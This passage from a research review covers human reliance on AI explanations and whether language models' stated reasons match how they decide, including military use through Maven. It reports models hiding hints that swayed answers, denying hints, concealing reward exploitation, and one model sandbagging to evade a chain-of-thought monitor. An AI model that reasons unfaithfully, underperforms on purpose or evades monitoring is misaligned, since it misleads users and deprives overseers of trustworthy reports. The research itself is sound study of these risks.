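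Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, people could take a lower payment in exchange for an explanation. They gave up more money for explanations in medium-difficulty mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted route than for written directions, as the argument implies.

The time and effort needed to check the AI may explain some of the earlier results. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted words could save them little time. LSAT questions took around a minute, but checking a two-sentence explanation meant going back to the question and working through the logic. Only about 2 percent of people reported using the LSAT explanations to check the AI. For reviews, about three in ten of those who mentioned using the highlights said they used them to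 read faster, which makes it easier to miss a sentence that contradicts the AI.

A maze is an unusually favorable case, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. The highlighted route therefore lets people check the answer, whether or not it shows how the AI found it. Most explanations of classifiers offer no such proof. A saliency map can show that a detector responded to a truck's wheels, but the analyst still has to decide whether the object is a truck. Vasconcelos and her co-authors acknowledge this limit and note that real systems rarely produce explanations as accurate as those in their study. The nearest equivalents in DARPA's program were the system that took users to the relevant part of a cooking video and PARC's maps of obstacles on a drone's route, both of which gave people evidence they could examine for themselves.

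### Averages over many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks where people choose among fixed options. On average, people who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

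Accuracy scores for people who judged beer reviews with the AI's answer and confidence had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. An effect of 0.09 would therefore raise their accuracy by about half a point, or one extra correct decision in about 200.

Even that may be too high. Haag graded the studies on how likely their methods were to bias the results. Common problems were not reporting how researchers assigned people to groups and removing participants afterwards.

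| Risk of bias | Average effect of adding explanations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | No |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| High | 0.28 | Yes |

These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so an effect close to zero could hide greater acceptance of the AI's answers in both, as it did with the beer reviews. A buyer worried about over-reliance would need separate results for each.

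Another meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which updates itself as new studies appear, is more favorable to explanations. It found that people gained more from working with AI when it provided explanations (p = 0.002). But the gain was measured against people working without AI, and it was also much larger when the AI was better at the task than the people were. If explanations lead people to follow a superior AI more often, the measured gain will rise even if nobody gets better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Experiments with explanations may also differ from those without in other ways, such as the task.

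Choosing a different kind of explanation does not clearly help. In Haag's data, explanations that show which features mattered had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences were not significant. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, found nearly the opposite order. Their 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications. Counterfactuals, such as what would have to change for the AI to approve the loan, made participants more accurate, but explanations based on features did not. People found the counterfactuals harder to understand, so a developer who relied on users' ratings might have discarded the most useful display. The benefit came mainly when the AI was right, so the study is better evidence that counterfactuals reduce under-reliance than that they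 reduce over-reliance. Unlike Buçinca and her co-authors, Cau and Spano found no significant difference between people who enjoy mental effort and people who don't.

The task may matter more than the format. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different decisions need different kinds of support, and recommends measuring both how confident people feel and how well they recover from the AI's errors. Feedback on results may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of 74 studies, identifies combining it with explanations as a promising way to help people and AI together outperform either alone. This fits the book reviews, where people seem to have learned from seeing the AI fail. Intelligence analysts may wait months to learn whether a judgment was right, or never find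 out, so training on old cases with known answers may be the only practical way to give them this feedback.

Explanations have a somewhat clearer link to trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20, which accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the correlation doesn't show whether the trust was deserved.

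### When the explanation is wrong

Explanations can contain mistakes, and people's responses depend on how easily they can spot them. When Nourani and colleagues paired answers about cooking videos with explanations from unrelated questions, people noticed that the explanations made no sense and rejected many correct answers. In the mazes, an explanation that showed a route through a wall helped people reject a wrong exit. On the LSAT questions, the researcher had made arguments for wrong answers sound like arguments for right ones, and people accepted more wrong answers.

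A flaw in an explanation can therefore be a useful warning if it appears when the answer is wrong and is easier to notice than the wrong answer. A developer who polishes every explanation until it sounds convincing removes this warning. Bansal and colleagues similarly concluded that explanations should inform users rather than convince them.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice for tutors, summarizes earlier research on displays that combine pictures and text. Misleading visual cues are often more persuasive than errors in the text, and when both are wrong they can reinforce each other. When the pictures and text conflict, people are more likely to question the AI. Participants in SRI's program study had complained about conflicting explanations, but removing every conflict might also remove one of the few visible signs that something was wrong. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), an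 experiment on incorrect explanations with 136 people, found that the effect of different forms of explanation depended on a person's cognitive style.

### Imagery analysts and editors

Few of these experiments involved anyone like the analyst in DARPA's call. An experiment by Stephen Hood of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the US government, came closer. For *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023), a National Intelligence University monograph, he recruited 75 imagery analysts, 47 of whom finished the experiment. They had an average of eight years' experience. Their task was to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images, with advice from what they believed was an AI.

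One group saw a single number, such as "4". The other saw a table of statistics for six models, along with each model's count. Hood had told this group how to read two of the statistics, which measure how well a model fits its data, and to prefer the model with the lowest values. Analysts who saw the table were off by an average of 3.94 cars, about a third less than the 6.06 for those who saw only a number (p = 0.03), though the sample was small.

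It is hard to say why the table helped. It did not mark the cars, so analysts could not use it to check the count, and the argument about the effort of checking gives no reason to expect a benefit. Hood had also drawn the numbers at random from a range centered on the correct answer instead of using real AI output, so no statistic could have helped an analyst decide which advice to believe. Analysts with the table stayed no closer to the AI's numbers than the others did. Hood suggests that people may have worked harder, but found no difference in engagement between the groups. The disagreement among the six models, whose counts ranged from 4 to 26 in the sample table, may also have made analysts more cautious.

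Hood writes that the experts engaged only grudgingly with the more explainable advice, but the monograph is inconsistent on this point. Its statistical results link the table to less dislike of the AI, while parts of the discussion report more dislike. The summary also says that analysts with the table reported relying on the AI more, but in the results they reported relying on it slightly less.

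A second experiment provides better evidence of reluctance. In it, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the agency counted errors in texts. Half of them could choose which display to use, and 68 percent of that half chose the single number. Of those who could choose, 89 percent finished, compared with 45 percent of those who could not.

Hood reports that people with the table again made fewer errors, and that people who could choose did equally well with either display. The second result suggests that the statistics themselves did not reduce errors. But the monograph gives the same averages, 3.30 and 3.90, for both errors and self-reported reliance on the AI. At least one pair is probably a mistake, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

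The preference for the plain number is consistent with what professionals told the IHMC team. In 2023, Hoffman and several colleagues published interviews with senior and mid-career professionals who had built or used AI and autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The interviewees wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. They also wanted access to engineers and vendors they trusted, and some needed to understand the system well enough to explain it to someone else. A display that explains one output at a time meets few of these needs.

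### From crowdworkers to professionals

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national-security context. Automation bias is their term for relying too readily on a machine's advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. The participants were members of the public, and the experiment tested advice rather than explanations. Still, it suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave military users more prone to over-reliance than no introduction at all.

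Knowledge of the task seems to protect people from over-relying on AI. *AI Knows Best?* cites research in which non-experts, who were less able to judge whether an answer was correct, were more likely to over-rely on it. Hood found something similar with crowdworkers who played film producers and used posters to decide which films to make. A random half received useful tips and came to think of themselves as experts. The others accepted the AI's recommendations more often when these switched between words and percentages after the practice round, although the change gave no information about the films. But a page of tips provides far less knowledge than an analyst gains from eight years of looking at satellite images.

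Professionals may also benefit more from AI than crowdworkers do. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from it than other participants (p < 0.001). An imagery analyst can check a marked vehicle faster than a crowdworker and has more reason to care about the answer. If Vasconcelos and her co-authors are right, both differences should reduce over-reliance. A large backlog would increase it, because time spent checking one image leaves less for the rest.

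As with the crowdworkers, the professionals' preferences are a poor guide to which display helps them. It is less clear whether explanations also make professionals accept more wrong advice. Hood's analysts did not follow the AI more closely when they saw the table, but a table of model statistics does not support a particular answer the way highlighted words or a written argument does. The radiologists in the Rutgers study mostly certified the AI when it agreed with their own diagnosis, which limits over-reliance only when that diagnosis is right. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that one way to isolate the effect of expertise is to give experts and laypeople the same task, but Hood gave the film posters to crowdworkers and the satellite images to analysts.

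## Whether a language model's stated reasons match how it decided (2022–2026)

The explanations in those experiments were mostly highlighted words, statistics or arguments that researchers had written. US military users now also work with language models, which write their own reasons. In November 2024, Palantir, the main contractor for the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map for analysts and targeting staff. An official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it has more than 100,000 users. CSIS, a Washington research center, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that language models let these users question the data in ordinary sentences, and can look for patterns in thousands of detections and help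 develop courses of action. CSIS also cites press reports that the military used Claude through Maven in the 2026 war in Iran. By September 2026, the Pentagon had moved Maven to other models, including ChatGPT and Grok, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). At a hearing that month, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Little is public about the reasons Maven's users see. Palantir's *Tools*, a documentation page for its commercial platform, describes a "View reasoning" option below each response, but this does not establish that Maven has one.

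### How a model writes an answer and its reasons

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far, starting with the user's question, and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the likeliest, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For a question *x* and a reply made of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and so on, the probability of the whole reply is

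P(reply | x) = P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) · …

The model produces both its answer and its reasons this way, but the order matters. Suppose a planner asks which of two roads a supply convoy should take, and mentions in passing that the commander prefers the northern one. If the model answers first, the word "northern" is already in the text when it starts writing its reasons. The remark about the commander may have made that word the most likely. But people usually justify a route by its distance, its bridges and the risk of attack, so a model that learned from human writing will probably cite those. Unlike the bird system described earlier, a language model uses a single network for both the answer and the reasons. Information about what influenced the answer may therefore still be available when the model writes its reasons, but the network doesn't have to use it.

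Many models now write their reasons first. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that models solve hard problems much better when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe this as two draws from the model *M*, first the chain of thought *c* and then the answer *y*:

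c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c).

The written steps *c* can affect the answer because they are part of the input to the second draw. The question *x* is also part of that input, so the remark about the commander can influence the answer without appearing in the steps. Berkeley's 2020 driving system had the same limitation. If an option such as "View reasoning" displays a chain of thought, the user sees more text written by the model, not a record of the network's calculations like the record MYCIN kept of its rules.

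Training does not ensure that a model's stated reasons match how it decided. A model first learns to predict human writing, which teaches it what reasons usually sound like. Developers then reward it for answers that are correct or that people rate highly. Rewarding correct answers does not reward the model for naming what led to them, and raters can judge whether an explanation is plausible but cannot see whether it is true of the model. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model's reasons are introspective explanations or rationalizations.

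### Hints that go unmentioned

The usual test is to add something to the question that should not affect the answer, and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), for example by attributing a suggested answer to an authority, or by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer always came in the same position. The models chose the suggested answer or the one in the repeated position more often, but their chains of thought did not mention these influences.

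*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example inspired by that study. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. The model justified its choices by age, skills and character, and never mentioned sex. Someone reading a single reply would have had no reason to suspect that sex had influenced the choice, because the candidate did have the qualities the model listed.

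*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, a visual pattern that marked one option, and information that the model had supposedly obtained improperly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The chains of thought that left out the hint were also longer than those that mentioned it, so a user cannot take length as a sign of openness.

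Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 hinted runs, or 29 percent. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's training than on its size. The two figures from the Anthropic test are therefore not typical of all models, and some newer models acknowledge hints far more often.

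Acknowledgment rates also varied by type of hint. When a user's opinion had changed their answer, models acknowledged it in only 53.9 percent of cases, so a planner who mentions the commander's preference may not learn that it influenced the answer. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A user who had unknowingly supplied the right answer might therefore take the model's agreement as independent confirmation.

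A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final replies. Young takes this to mean that models recognize the hint's influence but suppress mention of it when they reply. The models may instead be summarizing, since a short reply leaves out most of what came before. Either way, users who see only the reply will usually see no mention of the hint.

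These percentages are inexact because they depend on the grading method. Three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search can also count a chain of thought that mentions the hint only as a final check, with no statement that the hint affected the answer. Outright denials are easier to grade. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote they saw no hints in the question and then gave the hinted answer.

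### Incomplete or untrue

Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be a true account of part of the process. A network's calculations are spread over many components, and no paragraph could list everything that affected them. In their version of the hint test, with three small models, at least 80 percent of chains of thought failed. They then replaced each failed one with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one, so the written steps had helped produce those answers without mentioning the hint.

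The three-dots test, like the older tests it comes from, can make an accurate account of a model's reasoning look unfaithful. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short Claude models' chains of thought or added mistakes to them, and treated the reasoning as suspect if the answer stayed the same. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) recounts that, by this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. But a strong model may know the answer to an easy question without writing anything, so its answer would stay the same even if the original steps described its reasoning correctly.

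Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains of thought for each question, to see whether a hint missing from one would appear in another. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. When the hint was a visual mark or hidden data, extra attempts made little difference. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint was incompleteness.

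That conclusion is too favorable to the models. If every attempt had the same chance of mentioning the professor, a 13 percent chance per attempt would be enough to give a 90 percent chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts. A planner normally reads one reply, which at that rate would leave out the decisive factor 87 percent of the time. Researchers who want to know what goes on inside a model care whether an account is incomplete or false, but a planner can't learn from either kind whether the commander's preference settled the matter.

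Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may reveal unwanted behavior even if it does not match the model's calculations exactly. A monitor can catch plans to cheat if they appear in the text often enough, even if the text leaves out other causes of the model's behavior.

### Changing the facts in the question

Hints are artificial, and a model might disclose its use of ordinary evidence more often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin and colleagues, uses no hints and looks for contradictions instead. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be what determined the answer. Reasoning models did this less often than other models, but still did it.

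A more direct method is to change one fact at a time and see which changes affect the answer. The simplest version inserts a single word. In an example from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), adding "exultantly" to a sentence changed a model's judgment, and its explanation mentioned the word. In another example, adding "grayish" had a large effect, but the explanation didn't mention it. Few people would have guessed that "grayish" mattered, so the omission would have been hard to notice without the experiment.

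Matton and colleagues extended this to whole facts, such as a patient's age or symptoms. A second language model listed the facts in each question and rewrote the question with one of them changed or removed. The tested model answered every version 50 times. A fact's effect is how much the proportions of the answers changed, measured by the same divergence that the Berkeley team used to compare attention maps. Its mention rate is how often the model's explanations implied that the fact had influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effect and mention rate, so it is high when a model mentions the facts that affect its answers and leaves out those that don't.

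In one medical question, the model had to choose the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused food. The table shows three of the facts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Fact in the question | Effect on the answer | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
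| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental state affected the model's answer more than any other fact in the question, but the model never mentioned it. A doctor who reads that the model relied on vital signs might check those carefully and miss a mistake about the patient's mental state.

In another question, a rich man and a low-income man helped at a bake sale, and the model had to pick which was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always replied that it could not tell because their actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. The actions were equally ambiguous in both versions, so mentioning wealth had contributed to the refusal. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgments about social groups. Developers presumably approve of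 the refusal, but the model's explanation was still incomplete because it omitted the influence of wealth.

| Model | Score on social questions | Score on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored best on both types of question, but there were only 30 of each, so the uncertainty is large. On the social questions, its true score could plausibly lie between 0.42 and 1.00, and GPT-4o's between 0.24 and 0.86. The score also ignores how much harm an omission does. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of a social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the influence of safety training. The score is a correlation, so it means little when nothing in the question has much effect on the answer. In the bake sale question, each of the three facts had an effect of only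 0.03 on Claude's answer, so there was almost no effect for its explanations to match.

### When the reasons help someone predict

Newer models are less easily swayed by planted hints, so hint tests have fewer cases to count. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no workable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) proposed testing whether a model's stated reasons help an observer predict what it will do in similar cases, as faithful reasons should. This property is called simulatability, and testing it does not depend on finding cases where the stated reasons are false. The test differs from the failure prediction tests in DARPA's program because the observer predicts the model's answer, whether right or wrong.

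Researchers gave 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of people or situations and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. One task was to use details such as age, sex and chest pain to judge whether a patient had heart disease. Each question was paired with an altered one, which in this task described another patient from the same dataset who differed in no more than two details. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to the altered question, first without the explanation and then with it. The 7,000 pairs of questions covered health, business and ethics.

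If *A*₀ is the share of correct predictions without explanations and *A*₁ the share with them, the gain is *A*₁ − *A*₀. Because there is less room to improve when *A*₀ is already high, Mayne and colleagues divide by the most that could be gained:

normalized gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Explanations from all 18 models made predictions of the models' answers more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain, which is the share of wrong predictions that the explanations removed, ranged from 11 to 36.5 percent. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations achieved a normalized gain of 35.6 percent, and even a perfect predictor could have reached only 77.8 percent.

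This is the best evidence that the reasons current models give carry information about their behavior. But a sensible argument for an answer could help an observer even if it were unrelated to how the model reached that answer. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalized gain with its own explanations | With another model's explanations |
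|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by a statistically reliable margin. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But the advantage is small, since an outside model that knew only the question and the answer wrote explanations that were 88 to 95 percent as useful. Most of the gain could therefore come from general knowledge of what makes an answer reasonable. The models may also weigh evidence in much the same way, in which case one model's explanation would often be true of another.

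Some explanations also do harm that the averages don't show. All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though an observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue. The ethical dilemmas had the lowest normalized gain of the seven subjects, at 6 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for diagnosing diabetes.

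The predictors were language models, which can read an explanation thoroughly and apply it 7,000 times without fatigue. People in DARPA's program often failed to use correct explanations, so these gains don't show how much an analyst would benefit.

### Testing a supply-route recommendation

A military tester could run the same experiment on the convoy question with an analyst as the predictor. In this invented example, the model recommends the northern road, and its stated reasons are that the road is shorter and its bridges can carry the trucks. The tester writes 50 versions of the question, each changing one or two details, such as a bridge's load limit or the commander's preference. The analyst knows the original recommendation and predicts which road the model will choose in each version, first without seeing the stated reasons and then with them. The tester then runs the model on all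 50 versions. The analyst is right 28 times without the reasons and 31 times with them.

Accuracy has risen from 56 to 62 percent. The reasons removed a net 3 of the 22 errors, so the normalized gain is 3/22, or 14 percent. That would be near the bottom of the range for the 18 models.

A gain of three correct predictions could easily be luck, even if the reasons corrected three predictions and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). The evidence is weaker if the reasons corrected more than three predictions but spoiled others. The tester can tell which happened by sorting the 50 versions by how the prediction changed.

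| What changed | Versions | Correct without reasons | Correct with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distance or a bridge, which the reasons mention | 30 | 17 | 24 |
| The commander's preference, which they do not | 20 | 11 | 7 |
| All | 50 | 28 | 31 |

With the model's stated reasons, the analyst predicted 7 more answers correctly where the reasons named the detail that changed, and 4 fewer where they did not. After reading reasons about distance and bridges, the analyst stopped expecting the commander's preference to matter, but the model often followed it. Reporting only the net gain of 3 would hide this. If the proportions stayed the same, the tester would need about 300 altered versions for the net gain to be statistically significant, and the reasons would still be misleading about the commander's preference.

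Even a significant gain would not prove that the model decided on the basis of distance and bridges. The tester could ask a different model to justify the northern road and show the analyst that explanation instead. If the analyst again got 31 right, the stated reasons would have been no more informative than any good argument for the same road. The tester could also compare the analyst's score with that of a simple rule. If the model still chose the northern road in 32 of the 50 versions, someone who read nothing and predicted "northern" every time would get 32 right, one more than the analyst.

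The score of 31 is more informative than the gain because it shows that this analyst, even with the model's reasons, was wrong about 19 of 50 similar cases. That is a poor basis for deciding when to use the system. The test does not show whether the northern road is the right choice, since an analyst could predict every recommendation of a model that always picks the worse road. The tester can check whether the remark about the commander matters without an analyst, by running the question 50 times with the remark and 50 times without it and comparing the recommendations, as in the method of Matton and colleagues.

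### Training models to report on themselves

If training does not normally reward accurate self-description, developers could change the training. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations. On simple tasks, these models predicted their own behavior better than other models trained on records of it, but the advantage did not extend to harder tasks. OpenAI researchers tried a different approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and the reward for the report depends only on its honesty. A model that took a shortcut to score better on the task therefore loses no reward by admitting it. The reports became modestly more honest with training.

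Mayne and colleagues think that such training might also make ordinary explanations more faithful, and suggest using their own measure as a reward. Zaman and Srivastava warn that rewarding models for mentioning hints may teach them to do so without making them more open about anything else. Rewarding correct answers alone is not enough. When the Anthropic team did this, models acknowledged hints slightly more often at first, but the improvement leveled off. When models learned to exploit hints to earn rewards, they disclosed this less than 2 percent of the time.

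Another option is to compute the answer from the explanation itself, as MYCIN did with its rules. In a method that Lyu and colleagues call Faithful CoT, the model translates a question into a short program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. For the convoy, the program might add up each road's distance and a penalty for every weak bridge. A planner could be sure that those numbers determined the recommendation, but would not know why the model had chosen those penalties. The method works only for questions that a program can express, which excludes judging what an enemy intends.

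A more capable model can be harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought were substantially harder to monitor than those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer model had more control over what it wrote in its chains of thought. In tests where it was supposed to evade a monitor, it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately performing below its ability.

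Stated reasons could also leave out something the model could not do. If a model could not open the latest bridge survey and recommended the northern road anyway, its reasons might describe exactly how it decided, and the planner would still not know that the bridges were unchecked. A tester could look for such omissions by withholding the survey and checking whether the reply mentions the missing survey.

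## How people act on reasons written by language models (2023–2026)

A planner reading a single reply cannot run any of these tests. They have a recommendation and a paragraph of reasons, and must decide whether to follow the recommendation. Since 2023, researchers have measured what people do in this position, first with crowdworkers and more recently with doctors.

### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

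*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first such experiments, in which 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The first of five groups saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten passages that a search program had found in Wikipedia. The third group saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT used the same passages to judge the claim and explain its judgment. The fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and the fifth saw the passages together with the paragraph shown to the third group.

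ChatGPT judged 78 percent of the claims correctly. The table shows people's accuracy separately for the claims ChatGPT judged correctly and those it judged incorrectly, including for the groups that did not see its judgments.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's judgment and reasons | 87% | 35% |
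| Passages, judgment and reasons | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people who read ChatGPT's reasons were about as accurate as people who read the passages (74 and 73 percent), and took 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. That speed would appeal to an analyst with a backlog. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its reasons did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on its wrong answers as on its right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed a difference.

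Each group had only 16 people, and nobody saw ChatGPT's judgment without its reasons. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the over-reliance came from the reasons.

### What the reasons add to the answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared model answers that came with a paragraph of reasons, three links to sources, both, or neither. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. People gave their own final answers and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 7.

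| Shown with the answer | Accuracy, model right | Accuracy, model wrong | Confidence, model right | Confidence, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Reasons and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

People's accuracy was very low when the model was wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help. Even so, reasons made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong, as hand-written arguments had done in the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Reasons also raised people's confidence almost as much for wrong answers as for right ones. When the answer was wrong and had no links, 65 percent of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw no reasons, compared with 28 percent if they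 saw reasons.

A buyer who looked only at average accuracy would still choose to include the reasons. They raised accuracy by 11 points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong, so they would raise the average with any model that is right more than about 30 percent of the time.

The researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend, so every explanation was a rationalization. Yet in a preliminary study of 16 people using ChatGPT, many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, thought its supporting details at least partly described how it had reached its answer.

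### Longer reasons and false ones

Even if people often follow a model, they may still learn from its text when to doubt it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people and three models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a model's answer and reasons, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. This task resembles the failure prediction test in DARPA's program, except that here people saw the answer first.

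The researchers then compared pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and counted how often a person had given the right one a higher estimate. Guessing would produce a score of 50 percent. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 to 60 percent, while the models' probabilities, which users do not see, scored 75 to 78 percent. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the reader.

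In a second experiment, the researchers compared full explanations, typically 64 to 115 words long, with single sentences of about 9 words that gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People trusted the long explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54 percent of pairs, compared with 57 percent for the short sentences).

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, measured how much false reasons can change beliefs. Their 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and could revise each rating after an AI judged the statement. When the AI called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and by another 0.32 if the AI also gave reasons. When the AI called a true headline false,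 belief fell by 1.72 points, and by another 0.72 with reasons.

False reasons also changed ratings more than honest ones did, but this comparison is less informative because honest explanations often support what readers already think, leaving less to change. A more worrying result for professional users is that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after reading false reasons for it. But participants rated their own knowledge, so this result may reflect overconfidence more than expertise.

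The researchers produced these explanations by asking GPT-3 to complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" for a false headline, then picking the best results. They called the explanations deceptive, although GPT-3 had no intention to deceive. A model is in much the same position when it writes a wrong answer and then gives reasons for it, so the experiment is relevant to ordinary mistakes as well as disinformation.

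### Trials with doctors

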